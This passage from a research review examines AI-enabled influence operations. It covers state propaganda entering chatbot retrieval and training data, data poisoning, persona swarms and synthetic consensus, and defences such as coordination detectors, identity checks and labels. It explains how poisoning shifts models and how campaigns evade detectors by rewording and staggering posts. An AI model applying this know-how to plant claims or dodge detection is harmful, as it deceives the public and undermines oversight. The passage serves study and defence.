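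The experiment shows that propaganda can change an answer when it is the only source a model is given, as is roughly the case in a data void, but real searches usually return a mixture of sources. The four models tested, which included GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, were also old by 2026, and newer ones may evaluate sources better.

The Demos study also concerned retrieval. In *AI Manipulation* (2026), Miller, who co-wrote the study, reports that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, because the operation had spread it across many sites, making one source look like many. This tactic would easily mislead a chatbot that treats agreement between websites as a sign of reliability. Miller also notes that 98% of the pages his team audited let AI crawlers take unlimited text, but many ordinary websites do that too.

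### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for evidence about training data rather than retrieval. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

The increase is striking, but the total is still small. Common Crawl publishes a new collection of about 2 billion pages every month, so even if one collection held all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of small models by planting even less, 0.001% of the training text, but that text repeated a few simple preferences. Pravda's articles cover many subjects, from NATO to Emmanuel Macron, so far fewer of them support any one claim.

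A page in Common Crawl may also never reach a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of one multilingual model removed the Pravda network's domains before training. Other developers may not do this, and a claim can get past such a filter if somebody repeats it elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda articles as sources. Wikipedia's text is a standard part of training data.

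DFRLab next tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, had been trained on propaganda. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article. If it produced the rest almost word for word, the article was very probably in its training data.

The model passed this test for an RT article from January 2023 that spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The researchers recovered nothing from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the campaign's websites. Meta's filters may have removed those pages. Or each article may have appeared too few times for the model to memorise it, though the model could still have learned some of the claims.

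Whether these propaganda operations got into Llama depended as much on web design as on strategy. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which browsers run but Common Crawl's crawler does not. The archived pages that DFRLab checked therefore contained no articles. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one of them almost exactly, an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War.

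DFRLab could not run a useful test on Pravda, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. Newer models might have been trained on them, but companies seldom release large models without post-training, which makes a model much less likely to continue an article on request. DFRLab still concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is fair for the RT article, but for Pravda the evidence shows only that its articles reached the archive. The 250-document result that DFRLab cites in support concerned a rare trigger phrase, not ordinary questions about the war.

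Even the RT result shows only that Llama had memorised the article. A model that can recite an article may still call the article's claims false when a user asks about them. Researchers could learn more from a recent model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, by retraining a small version without any Pravda pages.

### Chinese state media in training data

The evidence about training is much stronger for China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) uses six linked studies to trace state media from the web into training data and then look for its effects in commercial chatbots.

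The first study measured how much Chinese state propaganda appears in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The researchers compared the dataset's 189 million Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared enough five-word sequences with these articles to suggest copying. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

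Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 1.64% includes copies of state media from anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia share includes only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other websites that had reused the wording, so a developer who blocked official outlets would have missed most of them.

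Commercial companies do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state media. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words of each and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web, so their training data probably included the state articles, or copies of them, many times.

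The third study is the only one that changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on scripted news. For comparison, they trained other copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar topics, or on general Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English.

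After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no effect. The other texts also made the model more favourable, but less so. The original model answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?", while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

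This experiment is evidence of cause and effect because the researchers chose the text themselves. But the model saw the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to be influenced more by text they have seen recently. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. The researchers say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

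### Differences between languages

If state media has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, because a model draws most heavily on training text in the language of the question. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 is not simply more positive in Chinese.

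When a language model was the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, both higher than for smaller models from the same companies. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. For countries with little press freedom, the models usually described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little or were more critical in the local language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the local country.

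A model might also answer differently in Chinese for reasons other than scripted news. Chinese speakers may sincerely think better of their government than foreigners do, and censorship removes much of what the government's critics write. Post-training may be less thorough in Chinese. The third study makes scripted news a likely part of the explanation, but it cannot show how much of the gap in GPT-4o comes from such news.

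*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) also found that language matters a great deal. It tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users on Russian war narratives. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted these narratives least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented one rejected them most strongly. The paper concludes that the mix of training text, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than where a model comes from.

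Direct control by a developer may still affect a chatbot's answers more than state media on the web does. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, the Chinese model gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of deliberate control from that of training data.

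Waight and colleagues describe their result for 37 countries as correlational and say that no single study is decisive. Nobody can observe a version of GPT-4o that never saw state media. They argue that influence through training data explains all six results better than any rival explanation. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

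### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and some of the articles are older than any chatbot. The Chinese case is therefore not data poisoning. However, it meets the other three premises better than the Pravda network does, because the text is in the training data, the models have memorised parts of it, and adding more of it changes their answers.

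Intent arguably doesn't matter, because a student who asks a chatbot in Chinese about the Communist Party gets the same slanted answer whether or not anyone planned it. She also can't see that the wording came from a government script. The success of unplanned influence also gives governments a reason to influence chatbots deliberately.

But if poisoning does not require intent, the category becomes very broad. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar influence in answers about vaccination schedules, which differ between countries and which health authorities publicise in consistent language. Few people would call that poisoning. Large institutions that publish a lot of free, consistent text will influence a chatbot more than others. FDD (2026), a study by the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, began when a routine query about the war in Ukraine produced citations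 mostly from Qatar-based Al Jazeera, a result that can occur without anyone having groomed the chatbot.

The balance of sources in training data can also shift because of what other publishers do. Li and colleagues examined state media in web data used for training, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump occurred mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers, not because governments published more. Government-controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of the total.

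Smaller languages are much more exposed. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the data and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, more than half of those pages come from outlets under government control.

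## How the three threats combine and where they conflict

Agents, personal data and planted text could complement one another. The opinion piece *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, by Rickli and Knappe of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes campaigns in which agents use personal data to fabricate public agreement and fill data voids with text that chatbots then repeat. Each study it cites concerns only one of the three threats.

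The main experiments on people also test the threats separately. The Levers study varied personal data, and the eight-week field experiment varied a chatbot's hidden instructions. The poisoning experiments measured what models wrote, not whether readers believed it. The closest thing to a joint test is a simulation in which language models take the place of people.

### A personalised chatbot in simulated groups

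Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, such as the claim that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason, then read the views of another person and, in most conditions, a chatbot, before answering again. This continued for seven rounds, with each person remembering the last four encounters. The researchers told the chatbot to agree with the person, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it the person's latest answer, a profile with traits such as religion, or no information.

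In groups with varied members, a disagreeing chatbot changed the average final rating by 0.123 points when it knew nothing about the person and by 0.211 points when it had the profile. The profile increased the chatbot's influence by about 70%, compared with 5% for personal data in the Levers study. A neutral chatbot gained little from the profile.

The simulated people are probably the reason for this difference. A language model played each of them from a profile, and the chatbot received the same kind of profile, so it had nearly all the information there was about them. A real person's religion, age and politics leave out most of what that person thinks. Models also differ in how they respond to social pressure. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed with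 it, while a dissenting minority was enough to change GPT-4o mini's.

The simulation did not include an influence campaign either. It had no swarm or planted text, and its disagreeing chatbot pushed supporters and opponents of a statement in opposite directions, whereas someone running a campaign would push everyone the same way.

### Agents as a source of text and data

According to Schroeder and colleagues, swarms could flood the web with invented conversations, which models would absorb when developers next retrain them. Real operators do produce large volumes of text, but the Pravda network does so by copying and translating existing material, which doesn't require AI agents.

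An outsider who wants to poison a model is also limited by getting text into the training data, rather than by writing it. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment posted on a web page has a low probability of being included. Agents could compensate by trying more pages, if the websites let them post that much. The volume of agents' posts has been observed, but it has only been argued that those posts could lead to a poisoned model.

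Agents could also collect data for personalisation, because their conversations reveal how each person reacts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments an hour and infer from the responses how people intend to vote. In the Iranian opposition network that Anthropic found, Claude profiled people in Iran and held conversations in an activist's name, so at least one operator has combined an agent with personal data. Anthropic's account does not establish that people's reactions in those conversations made later messages more persuasive.

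People may also react too rarely for agents to learn much. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses data from an experiment that exposed people to influence campaigns by bots designed to adapt. Of the 225 Americans recruited, only 86 actively used the experimental platform, and 32 of them did so daily. More data might help little anyway, unless reactions are much more useful than the questionnaire answers in the Levers study. It has therefore been argued, but not shown, that agents' observations improve personalisation.

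*When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, applies the same idea to extremism. Agents would identify vulnerable people, approach them through personas and tailor the conversations that follow. According to the article, there is no evidence so far of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation, and a persuasive agent would still need to make credible first contact, which is again the problem of exposure.

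### A chatbot with polluted sources

A chatbot that repeats planted claims could persuade people who would never visit the operator's websites. Experiments have tested the two steps in this process separately. Li and colleagues changed models' answers by giving them state media to retrieve, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people hardly noticed when a persuasive chatbot made more false claims.

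The findings on persuasive chatbots may not apply to a chatbot that picks up one false claim from a web page. The persuasive chatbots had instructions to change people's minds and filled their conversations with facts. A chatbot without that goal might mention the false claim once, with a warning that reports conflict. Brief remarks hardly changed opinions in the eight-week field experiment, but those remarks concerned a policy that users had usually not asked about. Someone who asks whether the tap water in Ostrey is safe will pay attention to the answer.

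Users might also trust the answer because the chatbot seems to have no stake in the matter. This explanation and the link as a whole are plausible but rest on argument rather than evidence. Researchers could test the link by randomly assigning people a chatbot with or without planted pages among its sources, then asking both groups what they believe.

### Synthetic consensus

Schroeder and colleagues argue that personas in many different communities could make an opinion look popular even across political divides, and that people would then adjust their opinions to match. This works only if people follow what they think most others believe and think the personas are independent voices. The platform also has to treat the personas' posts and likes as signs of popularity, or few people will see the posts.

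Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, tested forged comments under news items on three subjects, including the poisoning of the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, and found that a few were enough to bias readers' impressions of public opinion. Of three ways of preparing readers for such comments, only one worked, and only for a short time.

Changing people's impression of what the majority thinks does not necessarily change their own opinions. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same in each condition, and only the number of agents differed. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved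 opinions 0.16 points the other way. But five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, and on self-driving cars the number of agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also felt more pressure to agree with a group of agents than with a single one. One person in the single-agent condition (3%) reported such pressure, compared with 12% of those who faced three agents and 20% of those who faced five. They did not say that the information itself had influenced them more. Each condition had only about 30 participants, so these estimates are rough. Participants also knew they were talking to AI, and personas posing as people might create more pressure.

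This influence seems stronger on questions of fact than on questions of value. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people chat with three agents. In one condition all three agents opposed the participant, and in another only one did. Opinions on factual statements changed fastest and furthest when all three were opposed. Changes in policy preferences were smaller and less consistent. However, three opponents make more arguments than one, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of what they said.

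Some of Lee and Lee's participants became more convinced of their original view. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordination and resisted the message. A swarm whose messages are too uniform could therefore alienate the people it is meant to persuade.

#### How many agents a group would need

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. Players met in random pairs for 40 rounds, described the same abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were. The agents' only goal was to match their partners' descriptions.

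| Share of agents | Strength of the final consensus | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 8% higher | Agents, though not significantly |
| 33.3% | 23% lower | Humans |
| 50% | 14.5% lower | Humans |
| 75% | 0.725 | Humans |

Once agents made up a third of the group, humans adapted to the agents more than the agents adapted to humans. An operator could hardly reach that share on a national platform, but reaching it in a comment thread or a small chat group is more realistic. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, and more willing when the description was close to the one the rest of the group was using. In groups with 75% agents, people agreed less with the final description even though they had converged on it.

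People would probably give way less easily on politics than on how to describe an abstract shape, which few people have strong feelings about. The group that was 75% agents contained only six humans, and the result changed with the model. With a weaker model, the groups that were one-third agents reached about the same level of agreement as the group that was 75% agents.

Agents can also bring people's opinions closer together without anyone intending it. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about the health risks of red meat through networks of 25 positions. The network that was half human and half AI ended with less disagreement than the purely human one. But each network ran only once, and participants had to write what the group would accept rather than what they believed.

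#### Whether the voices seem independent

Ten people who have each tested the water provide better evidence than ten who read the same post about it. *The Illusion of Consensus*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports four experiments on whether people notice this difference. Participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent sources or from a single source that others repeated, even just after they had said that independent sources were more believable.

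*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* qualifies that result. In a mock social media feed, people gave the two kinds of agreement similar weight when they saw only a few claims, but gave independent sources more weight as the number of claims grew. This protects people from one account that repeats itself, but it would not protect them from a swarm, whose personas look like separate sources, unless something revealed that the personas were connected.

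#### Whether fake approval works

The part of the argument about the platform has the least direct support. Ranking software does reward engagement, and better-organised campaigners got more reposts in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues. But that simulation had no moderators to remove fake accounts or discount their likes.

Small tokens of approval do not seem to influence the people who receive them. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from either an account that looked human or an openly labelled bot. Across 2,442 posts and comments, the awards did not make users more active. Awards that a bot said it had given by lottery were followed by less activity, but this could be chance because the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Recipients were more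 likely to write back to the human-looking account. The experiment did not test whether fake approval makes a post more visible or more convincing to others.

Experiments have shown that forged comments can distort impressions of public opinion, and that several AI voices can sometimes persuade better than one. Anthropic and others have observed networks of personas, most of which drew little engagement. Researchers have argued, but not yet shown, that a swarm could change a population's opinions through synthetic consensus.

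### Conflicting requirements

Poisoning and personalisation conflict because belief manipulation probably works best when many public pages make the same claim, while personalisation tailors claims to different readers. If an operator publishes 10,000 texts that all make one claim about Ostrey's water, a model could learn that claim from all of them. If the operator divides the texts equally among 50 tailored claims, each claim has only 200. Messages in private chats contribute nothing to poisoning, because crawlers cannot collect them.

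The conflict may be milder in practice. In a study by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 tailored messages by changing the presentation but kept largely the same arguments. Such texts could still support a common claim, but the operator would give up much of what personalisation was supposed to offer, a different argument for each person.

Schroeder and colleagues' argument has a similar tension. They expect swarms to create an apparent consensus across political divides, and also to tell each community a different story so that groups drift apart. A swarm could do either, but on a single question the two aims work against each other. People who compared what they had been told with people in other communities would find that the consensus does not exist.

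Poisoning through training is slower than the other methods. A claim has to be online before developers collect their data, and it reaches users only when they release the resulting model, often months later. This delay suits lasting narratives, such as a favourable picture of a government, but makes the method useless for a rumour like the fake recording about La Paz's water supply, which had to work while the protests lasted. Retrieval can pick up a new page quickly, but the page may lose its advantage once journalists cover the story and fill the data void.

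Most of the effect of persuasion on opinions fades within a year. An operator aiming at an election would therefore want to hold persuasive conversations shortly before the vote. They would want to plant text in training data long before it, so they would have to guess early which claim would matter at the time of the vote.

Volume creates another conflict, because more text gives a poisoning attempt more chances to succeed but also gives investigators more to compare. Detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and a banned persona loses all the trust it has gained. Exposure does less harm to the Pravda network, which has few human readers to lose, but developers can remove its known domains from their data.

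Agents that stick to their message also fit in less easily with a group. When Chen and colleagues instructed agents to keep their own descriptions, the group's consensus weakened by 9.6%, although the agents influenced its content more. Agents that readily adopted other people's descriptions did not weaken the consensus, but they influenced its content less.

### A campaign as a chain of probabilities

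Suppose an operator uses both personas and planted text to convince the 10,000 adults of Ostrey that their tap water is contaminated. Every percentage in this table is an assumption.

| Step | Personas on social media | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| The route works at all (the accounts avoid a ban, or the claim gets into the answers) | 50% | 20% |
| An adult then comes across the claim | 4% | 2% |
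| An adult who comes across it believes it | 5% | 10% |
| Average number of adults convinced | 10 | 4 |

For the personas, the expected number of people convinced is 0.50 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10. This is the average of 20 people if the accounts survive and none if the platform bans them.

Exposure is the weakest step on both routes. If personal data made the personas' messages 5% more persuasive, as in the Levers study, the average number of people they convince would rise from 10 to 10.5. Doubling the number of adults who see the claim would raise it to 20. Even if the platform never banned an account and everyone who saw the claim believed it, the personas could convince at most 400 people, because only 4% of adults would see it.

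Using both routes raises the average to about 14 people. It also raises the chance of convincing anyone at all from 50% with the personas alone to 60%, which is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8).

This advantage depends on the routes failing independently. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the council publishes a test result so convincing that nobody believes the rumour. The average then falls to 7 people and the chance of convincing anyone to 30%. Adding a third or fourth route could not raise that chance above 50%, because every route fails if the council publishes the result.

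Parallel attempts matter most when a single success is enough, for instance if one newspaper printing the story would give it a large audience. Fifty independent attempts with a 2% chance each would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one success. But a swarm's attempts are unlikely to be independent, since they share an operator and perhaps a model. If the platform had a 50% chance of discovering the whole swarm before any attempt succeeded, the chance of at least one success would fall to 32%, and more attempts could never raise it above 50%.

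The routes could also affect each other. Someone who sees the rumour on social media may ask a chatbot about it. That helps the operator if the chatbot has picked up the claim, but otherwise it leads the person to a correction. In the *Misinformation Review* audit, only 5% of answers supported the false claim, so the campaign could easily lose more believers this way than it gains.

### Distrust as an aim

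Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome having their campaigns exposed, because news of manipulation can spread as much confusion as the manipulation itself. People who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones, and anyone can then dismiss an opponent as a bot.

Leaked files support part of this claim. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia studied more than 3,000 documents on the Social Design Agency, a contractor behind the Russian Doppelgänger campaign, which aimed partly to sow mistrust in Western democracies. They found that the agency exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position, and that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact. In an interview with Lawfare about leaked documents on the same campaign, the disinformation researcher Thomas Rid described a feedback loop in which believing in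 a huge threat helps create one.

Publicity can benefit a contractor without making anyone distrustful. *Russian meddling in U.S. elections* reports an experiment in which 916 American social media users read news about the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The news reports did not significantly change how much readers thought the IRA had influenced the public in general. But how certain the reports sounded affected how much readers thought it had influenced Republicans and Democrats, and those beliefs affected readers' confidence in elections. The evidence that such news harms trust in elections is therefore indirect and mixed.

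There is better evidence that warnings about misinformation make people doubt true information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and media coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Almost all of these reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland, and mostly not significant in Hong Kong.

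An operator who wants to spread distrust could benefit from this side effect without fooling anyone. However, if success and exposure both count as victories, no outcome could count as a failure. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure how much trust an exposure destroys and compare it with the harm the campaign would have done undetected.

Even a small loss of trust in true stories could matter, because most of what people read is true. Suppose 95 of the 100 stories someone sees are true, and a warning lowers the share they believe from 80% to 78% for true stories and from 40% to 30% for false ones. The person then believes 1.9 fewer true stories and only 0.5 fewer false ones.

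## Defences and what each can stop

Platforms, AI companies and governments can interrupt an influence campaign at several steps. They can remove the accounts that post its content, show the content to fewer people, make it less persuasive, or keep it out of chatbots' training data and search results. If two defences would weaken a campaign equally, the better one costs less and does less harm to honest users.

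### Detecting coordinated accounts

A platform that looks for coordination instead of judging content doesn't have to decide whether Ostrey's water is contaminated. It only has to detect behaviour that independent people would hardly ever produce, such as forty accounts posting the same link within a minute. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors continuously and submit them to public audits. They expect this to make campaigns costlier and easier to discover, but not to stop them all.

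Language models weaken the method because an operator can now give every account different wording. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured this effect in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran, then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to a copy of the data. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus posts that pushed a fictional story.

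The table gives each detector's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector rates a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector compares | Campaigns it catches | Campaigns it misses or handles worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
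| Time of posting | All within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | Shared link: 1.00 | No link: no better than guessing |
| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can defeat the first three detectors with almost no effort by rewording posts, staggering them and dropping the link. A detector that compares meaning works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English. But an AUC of 0.87 is less useful when ordinary channels far outnumber fake ones. On average, at most one of the ten channels this detector ranked as most suspicious belonged to the quiet campaigns.

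The detector could catch more of them only by also flagging many ordinary channels. To find 8 of the 10 channels in the hardest campaign, it flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compares words had a different bias, flagging 5 of the 8 Israeli channels during the war with Iran. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble a campaign even if nobody coordinates them.

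A real protest movement would presumably resemble a coordinated campaign, because its members all make the same demand. People persuaded by a campaign may also resemble part of it. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran their campaigns in a fully simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels began repeating the planted story, and the detector then flagged several of those channels.

None of the detectors worked well in that simulation. One language model wrote for all the simulated channels, so a typical ordinary channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The researchers conclude that simulations are poorly suited to testing such detectors. They also warn that ordinary channels on real platforms could become more alike as more people write with AI.

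The usual way to deal with false alarms is to investigate the accounts a detector flags before deciding what to do about them. Schroeder and colleagues would also require platforms to tell account holders promptly about a flag, so that they can contest it. A platform can also choose milder measures than a ban, such as ignoring suspicious likes when it ranks posts. This reduces the posts' exposure, and a genuine movement flagged by mistake loses some of its reach but keeps its accounts.

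### Detecting AI-written posts and adaptive bots

Another approach is to check whether a machine wrote the posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two models imitate 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the users' own messages.

The best detector reached an AUC of 0.969 on single messages from this collection. On posts by the fox8 bots, which ran on Twitter in 2023, the detectors reached only about 0.72. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised the best result on fox8 to 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. A persona that posts for months therefore gives a detector much more evidence than a single comment.

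The fox8 result probably overstates how well the detectors work, because those bots had already exposed themselves by posting ChatGPT's refusals. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' own data, text was harder to detect when it came from the larger model or from models that had been given examples of how the user replied in similar discussions. They say nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

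When bots are rare, a detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of bots while wrongly flagging 5% of people. It flags 90 bots and 495 people, so about 85% of the flagged accounts belong to people. AI-written text is also weak evidence of a campaign, since many people use chatbots to improve their own posts.

Some bots learn to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* tested 80 of them on an experimental platform with 225 human accounts. Training had rewarded the bots for influencing people and penalised them when an automatic detector suspended an account. The paper scores detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) and recall (the share of bots that get flagged).

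Participants' reports, weighted by how reliable each participant was, scored 0.582. The best single AI detector scored 0.749, but only after training on labelled bots from the same experiment, which a platform facing a new campaign would not have. People and detectors tended to find different bots, so combining them should help. The paper reports an F1 of 0.801 for the best combination, but this cannot be right, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which are listed as 0.741 and 0.746. The next-best combination scored 0.761, which is consistent with its precision and recall but barely better than the detector alone.

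The main weakness of human reports was coverage. Nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots. Four participants reported the same account in only seven cases, but six of those accounts were bots.

Detection also puts defenders at a disadvantage. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review of 215 papers, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can vary their text and probe a platform's limits with little effort, while defenders have to pay for verification and lose users' trust with every false alarm.

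### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Identity checks would avoid this contest by making each additional persona harder to create. A platform could require every account holder to prove once that they are a distinct human, for instance with an official document or a biometric scan. An operator who wanted a thousand personas would then need a thousand people or stolen identities.

Identity verification also burdens legitimate users. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of internet users have no identity documents and that biometric data creates privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers often depend on anonymity for their safety. The proposed solution is to let people post under any name after verification, using cryptography to show the platform that a real person is behind an account without revealing who it is. This protects dissidents only if they trust whoever issues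 the proof, which in many countries would be the government they criticise.

Criminals can hijack verified accounts too, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check periodically. They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, a thousand accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which might deter a spammer but not a state.

Identity checks are probably the strongest available obstacle to a large swarm, though this judgement rests on argument rather than a trial. They would do nothing about cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters post AI-written captions from their own accounts. They also would not have stopped the Russian front organisation in Latin America, which had recruited real people.

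### Limits on personal data

Governments can restrict how campaigns use personal data. The EU's Regulation 2024/900 limits targeting in political advertising and requires advertisements to name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose the audience, recipients must also be told the main criteria.

Since personal data made chatbots only about 5% more persuasive in the Levers study, even a perfectly enforced ban on tailoring messages would achieve little. A limit on using profiles to choose whom to contact might achieve more. But it would make it harder for an honest campaign to find voters who care about its issue, and a covert operator working from scraped profiles would ignore it.

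Telling people that they are being targeted seems to achieve little. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 1,767 participants saw political advertisements that either matched or did not match their personality, with or without a pop-up warning. Participants rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference.

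Another experiment, *Shielding citizens?*, found that notices modelled on EU and American proposals made its 1,331 participants more aware that an advertisement was trying to persuade them. That awareness may not be enough to protect them.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Labels are the most popular remedy with legislators, but the evidence that they reduce persuasion is poor. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

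In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, factual messages about unfamiliar policies moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The experiment could have missed an effect of about a point, but not one large enough to make labels an effective defence. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a label might matter more for an emotional or personal appeal.

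Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on a chatbot while people talked to it. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design, and a third saw that label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

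| What participants saw | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

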